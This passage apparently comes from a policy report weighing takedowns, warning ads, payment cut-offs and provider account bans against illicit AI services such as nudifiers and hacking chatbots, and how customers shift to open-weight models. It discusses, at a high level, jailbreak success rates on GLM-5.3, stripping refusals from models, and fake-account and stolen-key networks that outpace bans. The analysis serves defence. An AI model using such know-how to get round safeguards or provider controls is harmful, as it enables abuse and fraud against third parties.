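Police could test warning ads by introducing them in some regions before others. They could, for example, divide a country into 20 regions and choose ten at random. For the first 12 weeks, nobody would see ads. For the next 12, people in the ten chosen regions would see a warning when they searched for a nudifier, and after that people in all 20 regions would. Because the regions that go first are chosen at random, a home-visit campaign or a news story is unlikely to affect only those regions. The main doubt about the British booter ads was that something like this might have affected only the places where they ran.

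The outcome would be the weekly number of visits from each region to a fixed list of nudifier websites. Internet providers could count requests for those domain names without recording who made them. If a region's count typically varies by 15% from week to week after allowing for trends that all regions share, the standard error of the estimated effect is about:

0.15 × √(4/120) ≈ 0.027

Here 120 is the number of weekly counts in each of the four groups being compared: regions with early ads and regions with late ads, each before and after the first ads start. A study usually has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, so this one could detect a fall of around 8%. If a high count in one week tended to be followed by another high count, the study would need more regions or more weeks. The main bias is that someone put off by the ad may use a Telegram bot or a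 phone app instead. Visits to the listed sites would then fall by more than the number of fake images, and the ads would look more effective than they were.

The second study would apply the booter researchers' interrupted time series analysis to a seizure. It would count weekly payments to all known illicit model services, including those the police leave alone, so that customers who switch between known sellers are still included. Researchers could collect the payment addresses with crawlers, as Karami and colleagues did with PayPal accounts. They would need at least a year of data from before the seizure to estimate the trend and seasonal variation.

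They would also need several services, because weekly payments to a single service can vary too much to show a moderate change. EvilTokens received about 50 deposits a week. Even if payments arrived independently, a count of 50 would typically vary by about seven, or 14%, from chance alone. For a group of services with 500 payments a week, the count would vary by about 4%, which is small enough to detect a moderate change that lasts a month or two.

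The main bias in this design comes from sellers who hide after a seizure. If they change their payment addresses or share them only in private messages, the payments researchers can see would fall even if customers bought as much as before. Checking every checkout page each week would pick up new addresses that sellers still show openly. For sellers who close the page, researchers could report two estimates, one assuming their sales stopped and one assuming they continued at the old rate.

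## Which measures could work against illicit model services?

The best target is often the company whose model a service resells. Three services stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models, without police having to find the services' owners. A service that runs a downloaded model has no supplier that can cut it off. Warnings and payment cut-offs seem better suited to nudifiers than to hacking tools, because nudifiers sell to ordinary people. Most of this is inferred from booters, since almost nobody has measured the use of a model service before and after a countermeasure.

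### Takedowns

The booter seizures of December 2022 depended on preparation and cooperation from companies. Vu and colleagues had tested and ranked the working booters every week, and officers had made test purchases to check that the sites were selling something illegal. American companies then redirected the domains, and most visitors never found the booters' new domains.

Police can find nudifiers as easily as they found booters, because search engines list them. Hacking services are less visible. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that by early 2026 many underground AI services were being delivered through Telegram and sold in closed groups. An undercover officer can join such a group, but seizing a domain does not close a Telegram channel.

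Companies do not always cooperate. After the login software company Okta reported Poison Claude, the reseller of discounted access, Cloudflare put a warning in front of the service's main website, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. But by 16 July 2026 Cloudflare had declined to act against a second domain, which the service used to receive customers' questions. Existing customers could therefore presumably keep using the service, even though new ones saw a warning. Lin and colleagues reported 198 malicious chatbots to the platforms Poe and FlowGPT in late 2023, but about 70% of those on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT remained available.

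A court order is harder to ignore than a complaint, as the EvilTokens case showed, but police need evidence of a crime to get one. A reseller who only breaks a provider's terms gives police no grounds for a seizure, although the provider can sue.

Customers who buy through Telegram can also follow the seller easily, because the new address appears in the same channel. Nudifier customers are more like booter customers. Many type the address or use a bookmark, and both stop working when the domain is taken down. Those who arrive from a search engine can pick the next result.

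This is why closing many services at once should work better than closing one. Suppose there are 50 services, and a customer whose service is closed knows one alternative. If police closed only his service, the alternative still works. If they closed 25 at random, including his, there is a 49% chance (24 in 49) that the alternative is closed too. The booter record fits this. Attacks stayed down longer after the seizure of 15 domains than after the closure of Webstresser alone, although the longer slump also had other causes.

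Actions against nudifiers have been more gradual. San Francisco's lawsuit closed about 11 sites over a year and a half, which gave customers time to find others. Nobody has yet closed the ten leading sites on the same day.

The 2018 seizures also drove out people whom booters could not easily replace. An FBI agent told Collier and colleagues that the agency was putting most of its pressure on operators, and several of the trade's few server managers quit. A model service may not need such specialists. In February 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the makers of Xanthorox, a toolkit sold for writing malware and phishing messages, had built it from four free programs and other companies' models. If they quit, someone else could download the same programs.

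### Warnings

"DDoS is illegal" made a good advertisement because it was short, true and news to many of the people who saw it.

Ads could carry an equally simple warning about sexual images of real people. British police could write "Making a fake nude of someone without their consent is a crime". An American ad would need "sharing" instead of "making", because the federal law covers publication. Some nudifier users may think a fake picture does no real harm, as booter users thought of their attacks. That similarity is an inference, and nobody has tested whether such an ad reduces the use of nudifiers.

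A warning ad about tools sold openly for fraud would also be true, but most buyers would learn nothing new from it. Someone who pays $1,500 to join a service for stealing from company inboxes knows this is a crime, so the ad could only make him feel watched. It might have more effect on a teenager considering an $8 subscription to MessiahGPT.

A police ad saying "Using uncensored AI is illegal" would be false. People who search for an unrestricted chatbot include novelists and security testers, and most of what they ask is lawful. If police misled them, they might stop believing accurate warnings too. Police should therefore buy ads on searches that describe an unlawful act, such as undressing somebody in a photograph, and not on searches for "uncensored AI".

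A warning could also advertise the product. This risk is small with search ads, because the people who see them are already looking for it, but larger with a school talk, because most pupils are not. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pupils were about to try a nudifier, and a talk deters 10 of them. If it also leads 11 of the other 980 to try one, or just over 1%, more pupils will use one than if there had been no talk. Nobody has measured how many pupils a talk would deter or how many it would prompt. But publicity did make WormGPT's name valuable enough for other sellers to copy, so a warning should name the crime and not the product.

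As with booters, search ads would mostly reach newcomers. They would miss regular customers and anyone who uses a Telegram bot.

Mainstream chatbots may be an even better place for a warning. The British booter ads reached people just as they first looked for an attack. People who want fake nudes may now start by asking a mainstream chatbot, which refuses. The refusal could include a sentence about the law. To test the warning, the company could show it to a random half of the users it refuses and count how many in each group try again, though it would not see who went to a nudifier instead.

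### Payment cut-offs

Losing PayPal hurt booters because many customers would not go to the trouble of paying in Bitcoin. Nudifier customers would probably be reluctant to do so too. Many nudifier sites display familiar payment logos, which suggests that their owners think customers prefer to pay by card.

A payment ban would hurt hacking services less. Several took cryptocurrency in 2023, and in 2026 Poison Claude had 881 users and asked for payment in Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies.

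Model sellers might seem more vulnerable than booters to lost revenue, because answering questions costs money. But this depends on how they pay for computing. Let R be a seller's monthly revenue, V the costs that rise and fall with use, and F the costs that stay the same however many people subscribe. If V falls in step with revenue, the largest share of revenue the seller can lose before making a loss is:

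1 − F / (R − V)

The invented examples below compare three sellers, each with 100 customers who pay $35 a month.

| How the seller gets computing | Fixed cost | Cost that varies with use | Profit with 100 customers | Profit with 50 customers | Revenue loss that wipes out profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents hardware | $2,000 | $0 | $1,500 | −$250 | 43% |
| Pays a provider for each answer | $0 | $2,000 | $1,500 | $750 | 100% |
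| Uses stolen access | $0 | $0 | $3,500 | $1,750 | 100% |

A seller who rents hardware to run a model can be much more vulnerable to lost revenue than a large booter. If vDOS spent $3,000 a month on servers, it could have lost 93% of its peak revenue before making a loss. The model seller could rent a cheaper machine, but it might be too small to run the same model. A seller who pays for each answer spends less when customers leave, so he can stay in business with fewer of them. A seller who uses stolen access has no computing bill and can make a profit from a handful of subscribers.

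Payment cut-offs should therefore work best against sellers who rent their own hardware and whose customers still want to pay by card. Some nudifiers probably fit this description, but they do not publish their costs.

### The model provider as a shared supplier

A model provider such as OpenAI or Google is like a wholesale booter in that its resellers cannot deliver anything without it. But the wholesale booter was a criminal business that police had to find and shut down, while a model provider is a lawful company that can close an account without a warrant.

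A model provider's incentives resemble those of the hosting companies that let booters forge sender addresses. Those companies had little incentive to stop the practice because the victims were usually somebody else's customers. A model provider has more reason to act when a reseller is using up its free credit than when the bill goes to a customer whose key was stolen, unless that customer complains.

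Traffic with forged sender addresses fell after many network operators worked together to block it. They could do this without identifying booters, because no ordinary customer needs to forge an address. Model providers have no equally simple rule, since a criminal's request for code can look just like a programmer's. But they can make stolen keys and fake accounts less useful without judging what users ask for.

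OpenAI's retirement of its old models is the closest thing to a test of cutting off a supplier. Of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained, only four still worked in March 2024. Two of the other five had failed because they lost their websites, and three because they needed the old models. The test exaggerates what a provider can achieve, because two of those three were programs sold for a single payment. Their sellers had already been paid and had little reason to switch them to a newer model, whereas a seller with monthly subscribers would try harder to do so.

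Illicit services may depend on commercial models more often than their sellers admit. Xanthorox's sellers advertised a private, self-hosted AI, but Google's investigators found that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox but did not report whether the service kept running on other companies' models.

### Can providers close accounts faster than sellers open them?

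Closing accounts works only if sellers lose them faster than they can replace them. For a few weeks in 2014, PayPal closed most booters' accounts faster than they could replace them.

Some resellers of AI models can keep up with account bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In such networks, a new account replaces each one that Anthropic bans. This network served an AI lab that was copying Claude's abilities, so it was probably much better funded than a typical seller of hacking tools. But small sellers can use similar methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that criminals and state-backed hackers now pool accounts and automate sign-ups.

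Making new accounts more expensive to open may work better than closing old ones faster. Poison Claude used accounts with $100 of free credit from Amazon and charged customers 5% to 15% of the official price, according to Okta. At those rates, one account's credit brought in $5 to $15. Amazon offered another $100 for completing certain tasks, which would raise the maximum to $30. If getting past an identity check cost more than that, each new account would lose money. The service's flat monthly plans may have brought in more, since some subscribers use less than they pay for.

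Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. The effect on resellers is unknown. Resellers could pay other people to pass the check, but each account would then cost them more.

Identity checks don't stop the use of stolen keys, because the real owner has already passed them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who used one stolen key for about three weeks. If every key lasted that long, a reseller who needed 50 working keys at once would have to steal about 17 a week. If each key lasted only a day, he would have to steal 350 a week.

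Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived credentials. It sells a system for this, so it stands to gain from the advice, but the principle is sound. The benefit is smaller if a thief also steals the secret that a program uses to request new credentials.

Sellers can also use several providers. Okta describes gateway software that connects a service to several companies' models, so losing one account causes less disruption. Anthropic shares technical signs of abuse with other AI companies and cloud providers, which could help them close related accounts at the same time. Anthropic has not published figures on how often this happens.

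Services that run open-weight models have no model provider that can cut them off. The nearest equivalent is the company that rents them hardware. That company can close an account after a complaint, but it doesn't normally see what customers ask the model, so it would have to rely on outside evidence such as a test purchase.

### Which measure suits which service

In the table, "measured" means someone has counted a result among model services. "Inferred" means the judgment is based on evidence from booters or on how the service works, and "unknown" means neither is enough to support a judgment.

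| Service | Takedown | Warning | Payment cut-off | Action by the model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking or fraud service using its own accounts with a provider | Weak if it sells through Telegram (inferred) | Weak, as most buyers know the law (inferred) | Weak if customers already pay in cryptocurrency (inferred) | Stopped three services (measured); effect on customers unknown |
| Hacking or fraud service using stolen accounts | Weak if it sells through Telegram (inferred) | Weak (inferred) | Weak, as the seller has no computing bill (inferred) | Strong if stolen keys soon stop working (inferred) |
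| Hacking or fraud service running an open-weight model | Weak against one shop (inferred); unknown against many at once | Weak (inferred) | Could close small sellers that take cards (inferred) | None, as there is no account to close (inferred) |
| Nudifier | Closes sites (measured); effect on use unknown | Promising for newcomers (inferred) | Promising where customers pay by card (inferred) | Unknown, as it is unclear how many use a commercial model |

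The table leaves out lawful chatbots with few restrictions, because none of these measures should be used against them. It also leaves out sellers who take the money and deliver nothing. Police could truthfully warn buyers that many such products are scams.

### Who decides what is illicit?

The measures that avoid courts are fast, but they give private companies a lot of power. Civitai banned all images of real people because payment companies demanded it, though no legislature or court had set that rule. If a website loses one card processor, the others may refuse it for the same reason.

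Police can also apply informal pressure. A phone call from an FBI agent was enough to make HackForums close its booter section. Collier and colleagues warn that the newer methods move police work towards specialist agencies that are less accountable to the public than local police.

One reply is that closing an account does less damage than an arrest and is easier to reverse, which matters when many customers are teenagers. Payment companies also have to choose whom they serve, and few people would want them to serve a site that digitally undresses strangers in photographs. This reply is convincing when an investigator has confirmed, by making a purchase, that the service sells something unlawful, but much less so when a company drops a whole category of lawful business because some of it looks risky.

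Payment bans can also harm lawful adult sites, because a payment company that cannot easily distinguish a nudifier from a site for fictional role-play may drop both. Civitai's payment processor left even after the site had tightened its rules, which gives other sites less reason to cooperate. Under a fairer policy, the payment company would tell a site which product broke which rule, give it time to remove that product, and let it appeal to someone who had not made the original decision. Payment companies could also publish how many sites they drop and why.

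Security researchers need answers that models often refuse to give, so providers offer some of them special access. But Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for security research, education and startups, and it has tightened the checks on all three. Extra checks make fraud harder but delay honest applicants, especially those without a well-known employer. Providers could start unknown researchers with a small allowance and raise it as they build a record.

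Many customers of unauthorised resellers are not criminals either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) links this market to regional bans and to prices that individual researchers and students can't afford. These customers may be breaking a provider's terms, but most presumably want the ordinary model with its safety limits. Cheaper access for students would take some business away from resellers without banning anyone, but it would not help people in countries where the provider refuses to sell.

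### How often do providers ban the wrong people?

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures on bans and appeals for the first half of 2026. In January, Anthropic had published the same kinds of figures for the second half of 2025.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
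| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's account bans rose about eightfold and its reversals about 25-fold. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to reverse its decisions. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, so they don't show how many illicit services it stopped.

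The number of mistaken bans is also unknown, because more than 96% of banned users did not appeal. If they had been wrongly banned as often as those who appealed, about 1.2 million of the bans in the first half of 2026 would have been mistakes. The number is probably much lower, since someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal. But some innocent users must also have given up without appealing.

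Anthropic could better estimate the share of bans that are mistaken by having independent reviewers check a random sample. If about 1% were mistaken, a sample of 4,200 would give the rate to within 0.3 percentage points. Repeating the check every six months would show whether a rise in bans also brought a rise in mistakes.

Providers can also reduce the harm of each mistake. When the evidence is weak, they can block a single request or limit an account while someone reviews it. They can let a banned customer download old conversations and files, provided these contain nothing illegal. A stolen key needs a faster response, but the provider can disable the key without closing the owner's account.

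## Where would displacement defeat these measures?

Displacement would most easily defeat measures against services that sell hacking help from an open-weight model, because their customers can download much the same model and nobody can recall it once it is released. Displacement should matter less where customers pay to avoid doing the work themselves, as nudifier customers seem to, or where the service supplies more than a model. These are inferences, because nobody has tracked where customers went after a model service was shut down.

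### What a customer can use instead

Some customers will give up when a service disappears. The rest have four main substitutes:

| Substitute | Skill needed | Cost | Quality | Who could trace the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another paid illicit service | Very little | $8 to $75 a month for those reported in August 2026 | Uncertain, and some sellers deliver nothing | The seller, and police who seize its records |
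| A mainstream model, told a false story | Persistence, as workarounds soon fail | Free, or an ordinary subscription | The best, when it answers | The provider |
| A lawful host with few restrictions | Very little | Low, often charged by use | Varies by model | The host and its payment company |
| An open-weight model on the user's own computer | Enough to install it and fix problems | Electricity, for someone who owns a suitable computer | Lower than the best models | Almost nobody after the download |

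Customers can also do without AI. Beginners on hacking forums often prefer ready-made attack scripts. But in 2023, Lin and colleagues found that conventional malware cost about $399, compared with $5 to $199 for a model service.

Booter customers moved to other paid services, which left them within reach of the next seizure. Lying to a mainstream chatbot is harder than it used to be. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested simple ways around the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. These methods worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3, but never on Claude models with their safeguards on. However, the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and a determined user would try more than simple methods. Many criminals don't need to lie, because the programming help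 they want looks like anyone else's.

Lawful hosts are a newer option. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes Venice.ai, which offers 144 models, some mainstream and some openly uncensored. Venice commissioned one that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. It charges $0.20 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) for one of its uncensored models, so sending 2,000 questions of 500 tokens each would cost 20 cents, though the answers cost extra.

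Police have no grounds to seize such a host, but it can act as a shared supplier. 10a Labs found 77 public software projects that use either Venice's service or the model it commissioned, including at least one copy of WormGPT. Venice can close the account of a project that sends its prompts to the service, but it cannot stop one that runs a downloaded copy of the model.

A person who runs a model privately may not need a version stripped of its refusals. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Stripped models still refuse some unsafe requests. They complied with 74.1% of them in a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites.

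### A downloaded model keeps working

A booter customer buys continuing access to somebody else's attack servers, so the subscription becomes worthless when police seize the booter. A customer with a copy of the booter's software would still need servers that can forge addresses and an up-to-date list of machines that will reflect traffic.

A downloaded model is a file that needs no upkeep. It still works after its developer withdraws it, after police arrest whoever shared it, and without an internet connection. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the risk from releasing a dangerous model for download as "persistent and irreversible". The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or repair the safeguards.

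Copies also spread quickly. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies of them, or about 2.4 per original. People other than the original uploaders made most of the copies, often at users' request, so removing an original leaves the copies available. The totals are approximate because an AI system sorted the entries and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

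Removing the most prolific accounts might not take their models out of circulation. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs writes that that account's models persist as copies elsewhere, but does not report how many it found. Anyone who had already downloaded one can keep using it.

Supply would also recover faster than it once did. Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how the model works. A free tool then automated the job, and the number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

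Removing models from popular websites could still deter newcomers, who would have to search harder to find them. It would also affect people with lawful reasons to use the models. 10a Labs classified only 25% of 1,643 public applications built on uncensored models as explicitly malicious, and the rest as ambiguous.

A downloaded model gains no new knowledge, so it gradually becomes less useful for hacking as companies fix the flaws described in its training data. But a model that writes convincing romance-scam messages today will probably still do so in five years.

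### How far behind are open-weight models?

If open-weight models were years behind the best closed ones, customers who moved to them would lose a lot of capability. The gap is now a matter of months:

| What researchers compared | Open-weight model | Behind the best closed models by |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (best American model) | 177 days |
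| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |

The first two figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of AI ability. Companies may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private.

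Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the October figure comes from the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), while the leading models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

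The July figure comes from AISI, which found that on short hacking tasks GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of a closed model from February 2026, four months before GLM-5.2's release.

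These figures do not show that the gap widened between July and October, because AISI measured from one release date to another, while Epoch AI measured back from October. When GLM-5.3 came out in August, it matched a level first reached only four or five months earlier. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro grew in the same way, from 64 days at its release to 93 a month later. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months at release, so open-weight models have probably been catching up in hacking ability.

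Open models may be further behind than public tests suggest, because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

### What runs on a home computer

The best open-weight models are far too large to run on most home computers. Kimi K3, an earlier version of the current leader, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory. At the same compression, a model with eight billion parameters would need about four gigabytes, which many laptops can handle. The people who make uncensored models seem to be designing for such computers, since 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found had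 three to eight billion parameters.

Customers who switch to running a model at home therefore usually get something much weaker than the 93-day gap suggests. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best closed models within a year or less. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. If the finding held for hacking, a home computer could match that model by about April 2027. The finding predates Mythos and covers general performance, so matching its hacking ability may take longer.

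As hardware requirements fall, more people can run a model themselves, and they lose less by leaving a paid service. Some people who use models to write fraudulent emails may already lose nothing by switching.

Renting a computer avoids the hardware problem, but the user again has to pay a company that can close the account. Renting need not be expensive. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, compared with about $85 for two closed models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

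### How much would a takedown achieve?

A simple formula shows how displacement reduces the benefit of a measure:

Net reduction = s × r × (1 − d × k)

Here s is the share of all harm done through paid services, and r is the share of the use of those services that the measure interrupts. A share d of the interrupted users moves to a substitute, where each does k times as much harm as before.

Suppose s = 0.6, r = 0.8, d = 0.5 and k = 0.9. Out of every 100 units of harm, 60 pass through paid services and the measure interrupts 48. Half of the affected users move and then cause 24 × 0.9 = 21.6 units. The net reduction is 48 − 21.6 = 26.4 units, or about 26%. If 90% move, the net reduction is only about 9%.

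All of these inputs are invented, and nobody has measured any of them for model services. The formula is useful for seeing which ones matter:

| s | r | d | k | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 26% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −4% |

The third row may be more accurate for hacking. Forum research suggests that criminals mostly use mainstream chatbots, so closing every illicit service would not affect most AI-assisted hacking. For fake nudes, s is probably higher, because customers want a product that makes the images for them.

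In the last row, the measure increases harm. This happens whenever d × k is greater than 1, which requires users to do more harm after moving. They might do so if, for example, they leave a poor service built on an old model and install a better model themselves. If half of the users move, k would have to exceed 2, which seems unlikely, but if 90% move, k only has to exceed 1.11.

Where users go also determines what a second takedown can achieve. After the measure in the first row, 73.6 units of harm remain. If everyone who moved now uses another paid service, 33.6 of those units still pass through such services, and a second takedown like the first would remove 20% of the remaining harm. If they all run their own models instead, only 12 units are still within reach, and the second takedown would remove 7%. Police can close booters repeatedly because the customers mostly have to move to another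 booter.

The formula does not account for how long a reduction lasts or for newcomers. If the 26% reduction lasted only six weeks, as the fall in attacks did after the booter seizures of December 2022, the reduction over a year would be about 3%. But a measure that keeps newcomers from finding a service could prevent harm that the formula does not count.

### Common harm and severe harm

The total amount of harm can hide the difference between common and rare harms. Much of the harm is common and takes little skill to cause, such as a fake nude of a classmate or a clumsy fraudulent email. A break-in that shuts down a hospital is rare, but one case can do more damage than thousands of small ones.

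Suppose 990 casual users each cause one unit of harm a year and ten skilled criminals each cause 300. A takedown stops 80% of the casual users and one of the skilled criminals. The number of users falls by 79%, but total harm falls by only 27% because nine of the ten skilled criminals are still active.

Losing casual customers can greatly reduce common harm. These customers are numerous, have little commitment and often act on impulse, so a missing website or a refused card payment may be enough to stop them. Skilled criminals have more to gain and can solve technical problems, and many may never have needed a paid service. Hughes and colleagues draw a related distinction between harm that people can do with a product as it comes and harm that requires the skill to adapt a model. Closing illicit services mainly reduces the first kind.

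Recent experiments show that a skilled attacker could build browser attacks without any illicit service. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes before they reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, found that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from these fixes to build attacks on the browser. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. The model succeeded against six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Losing access to a $35 subscription will not stop an attacker who can spend that much on one attack.

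There is little public sign so far that criminals have used GLM-5.3 this way. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), said that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October 2026, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. But a month is a short time, and an attack planned on a private computer leaves no record of which model the attacker used.

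Long attacks also remain difficult. AISI's simulated company network required an attacker to complete 32 steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model until step 11 and then stalled, even though the network had no defenders.

Takedowns can still reduce severe harm when a service sells more than a model. EvilTokens also got its customers into victims' email accounts. A customer who downloaded a chatbot after EvilTokens closed would have help searching inboxes but would still need a way to get into them. To replace the service, the customer would have to build the rest of the operation or find another seller.

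### Is displacement usually partial?

Research on ordinary crime gives some reason to expect that displacement would not defeat these measures. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 checks for it, and in 27%, crime also fell somewhere the measure had not targeted. When displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the original reduction in crime.

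People may not switch to an alternative even when one exists. In 1980 West Germany began to fine motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. This made impulsive motorbike thieves easy to notice, because few had a helmet with them. According to Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (1989), annual motorbike thefts fell from about 153,000 to 54,000 by 1986, while car thefts rose by only about 6,000. Even if displaced motorbike thieves committed all the extra car thefts, these offset about 6% of the fall in motorbike thefts.

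A casual nudifier customer may be in a similar position, since installing a free model takes more effort than uploading a photograph. The booter record also fits this view, since most visitors did not follow seized sites to their new addresses and few vDOS customers switched from PayPal to Bitcoin. Vu and colleagues cite a study of cybercrime forums in which some users said they had moved to other sites after police action, while others stopped or changed their practices.

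The comparison with ordinary crime has limits. Evaluations of measures against physical crime most often check whether crime moved to nearby streets, so they can miss criminals who change their methods. Installing a model also gets much easier each year, unlike breaking into a car, and a user has to do it only once.

No one has directly measured how many casual users install models themselves. Download counts don't show this, because they also include researchers, hobbyists and automated systems. The best indirect evidence is the number of new applications in 10a Labs' study, which rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before uncensored models became much easier to make, and coincided with the growth of a service that makes them easier to install. Convenience therefore seems to matter more than the number of models available.

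These were programmers, however, and their applications had small audiences. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 "stars" (bookmarks that users give to software they like), or about seven per project. Projects for sexual role-play and stories averaged 3.7. Many were probably personal experiments.

Customers can also avoid the work of installing a model by using one that somebody else has installed. 10a Labs found 110 projects that mention Telegram, where a bot can give people without technical skills access to an uncensored model. A customer who moves to such a bot still depends on its operator to keep a computer running and on Telegram not to remove the bot.

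Casual users who belong to a hacking forum may find it easier to move to an alternative than those who act alone. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to hacking value the company and identity that a forum offers as much as the knowledge. A forum member whose service closes can ask others what they use and get help when an installation fails, while a teenager who uses a nudifier in secret has fewer people to ask.
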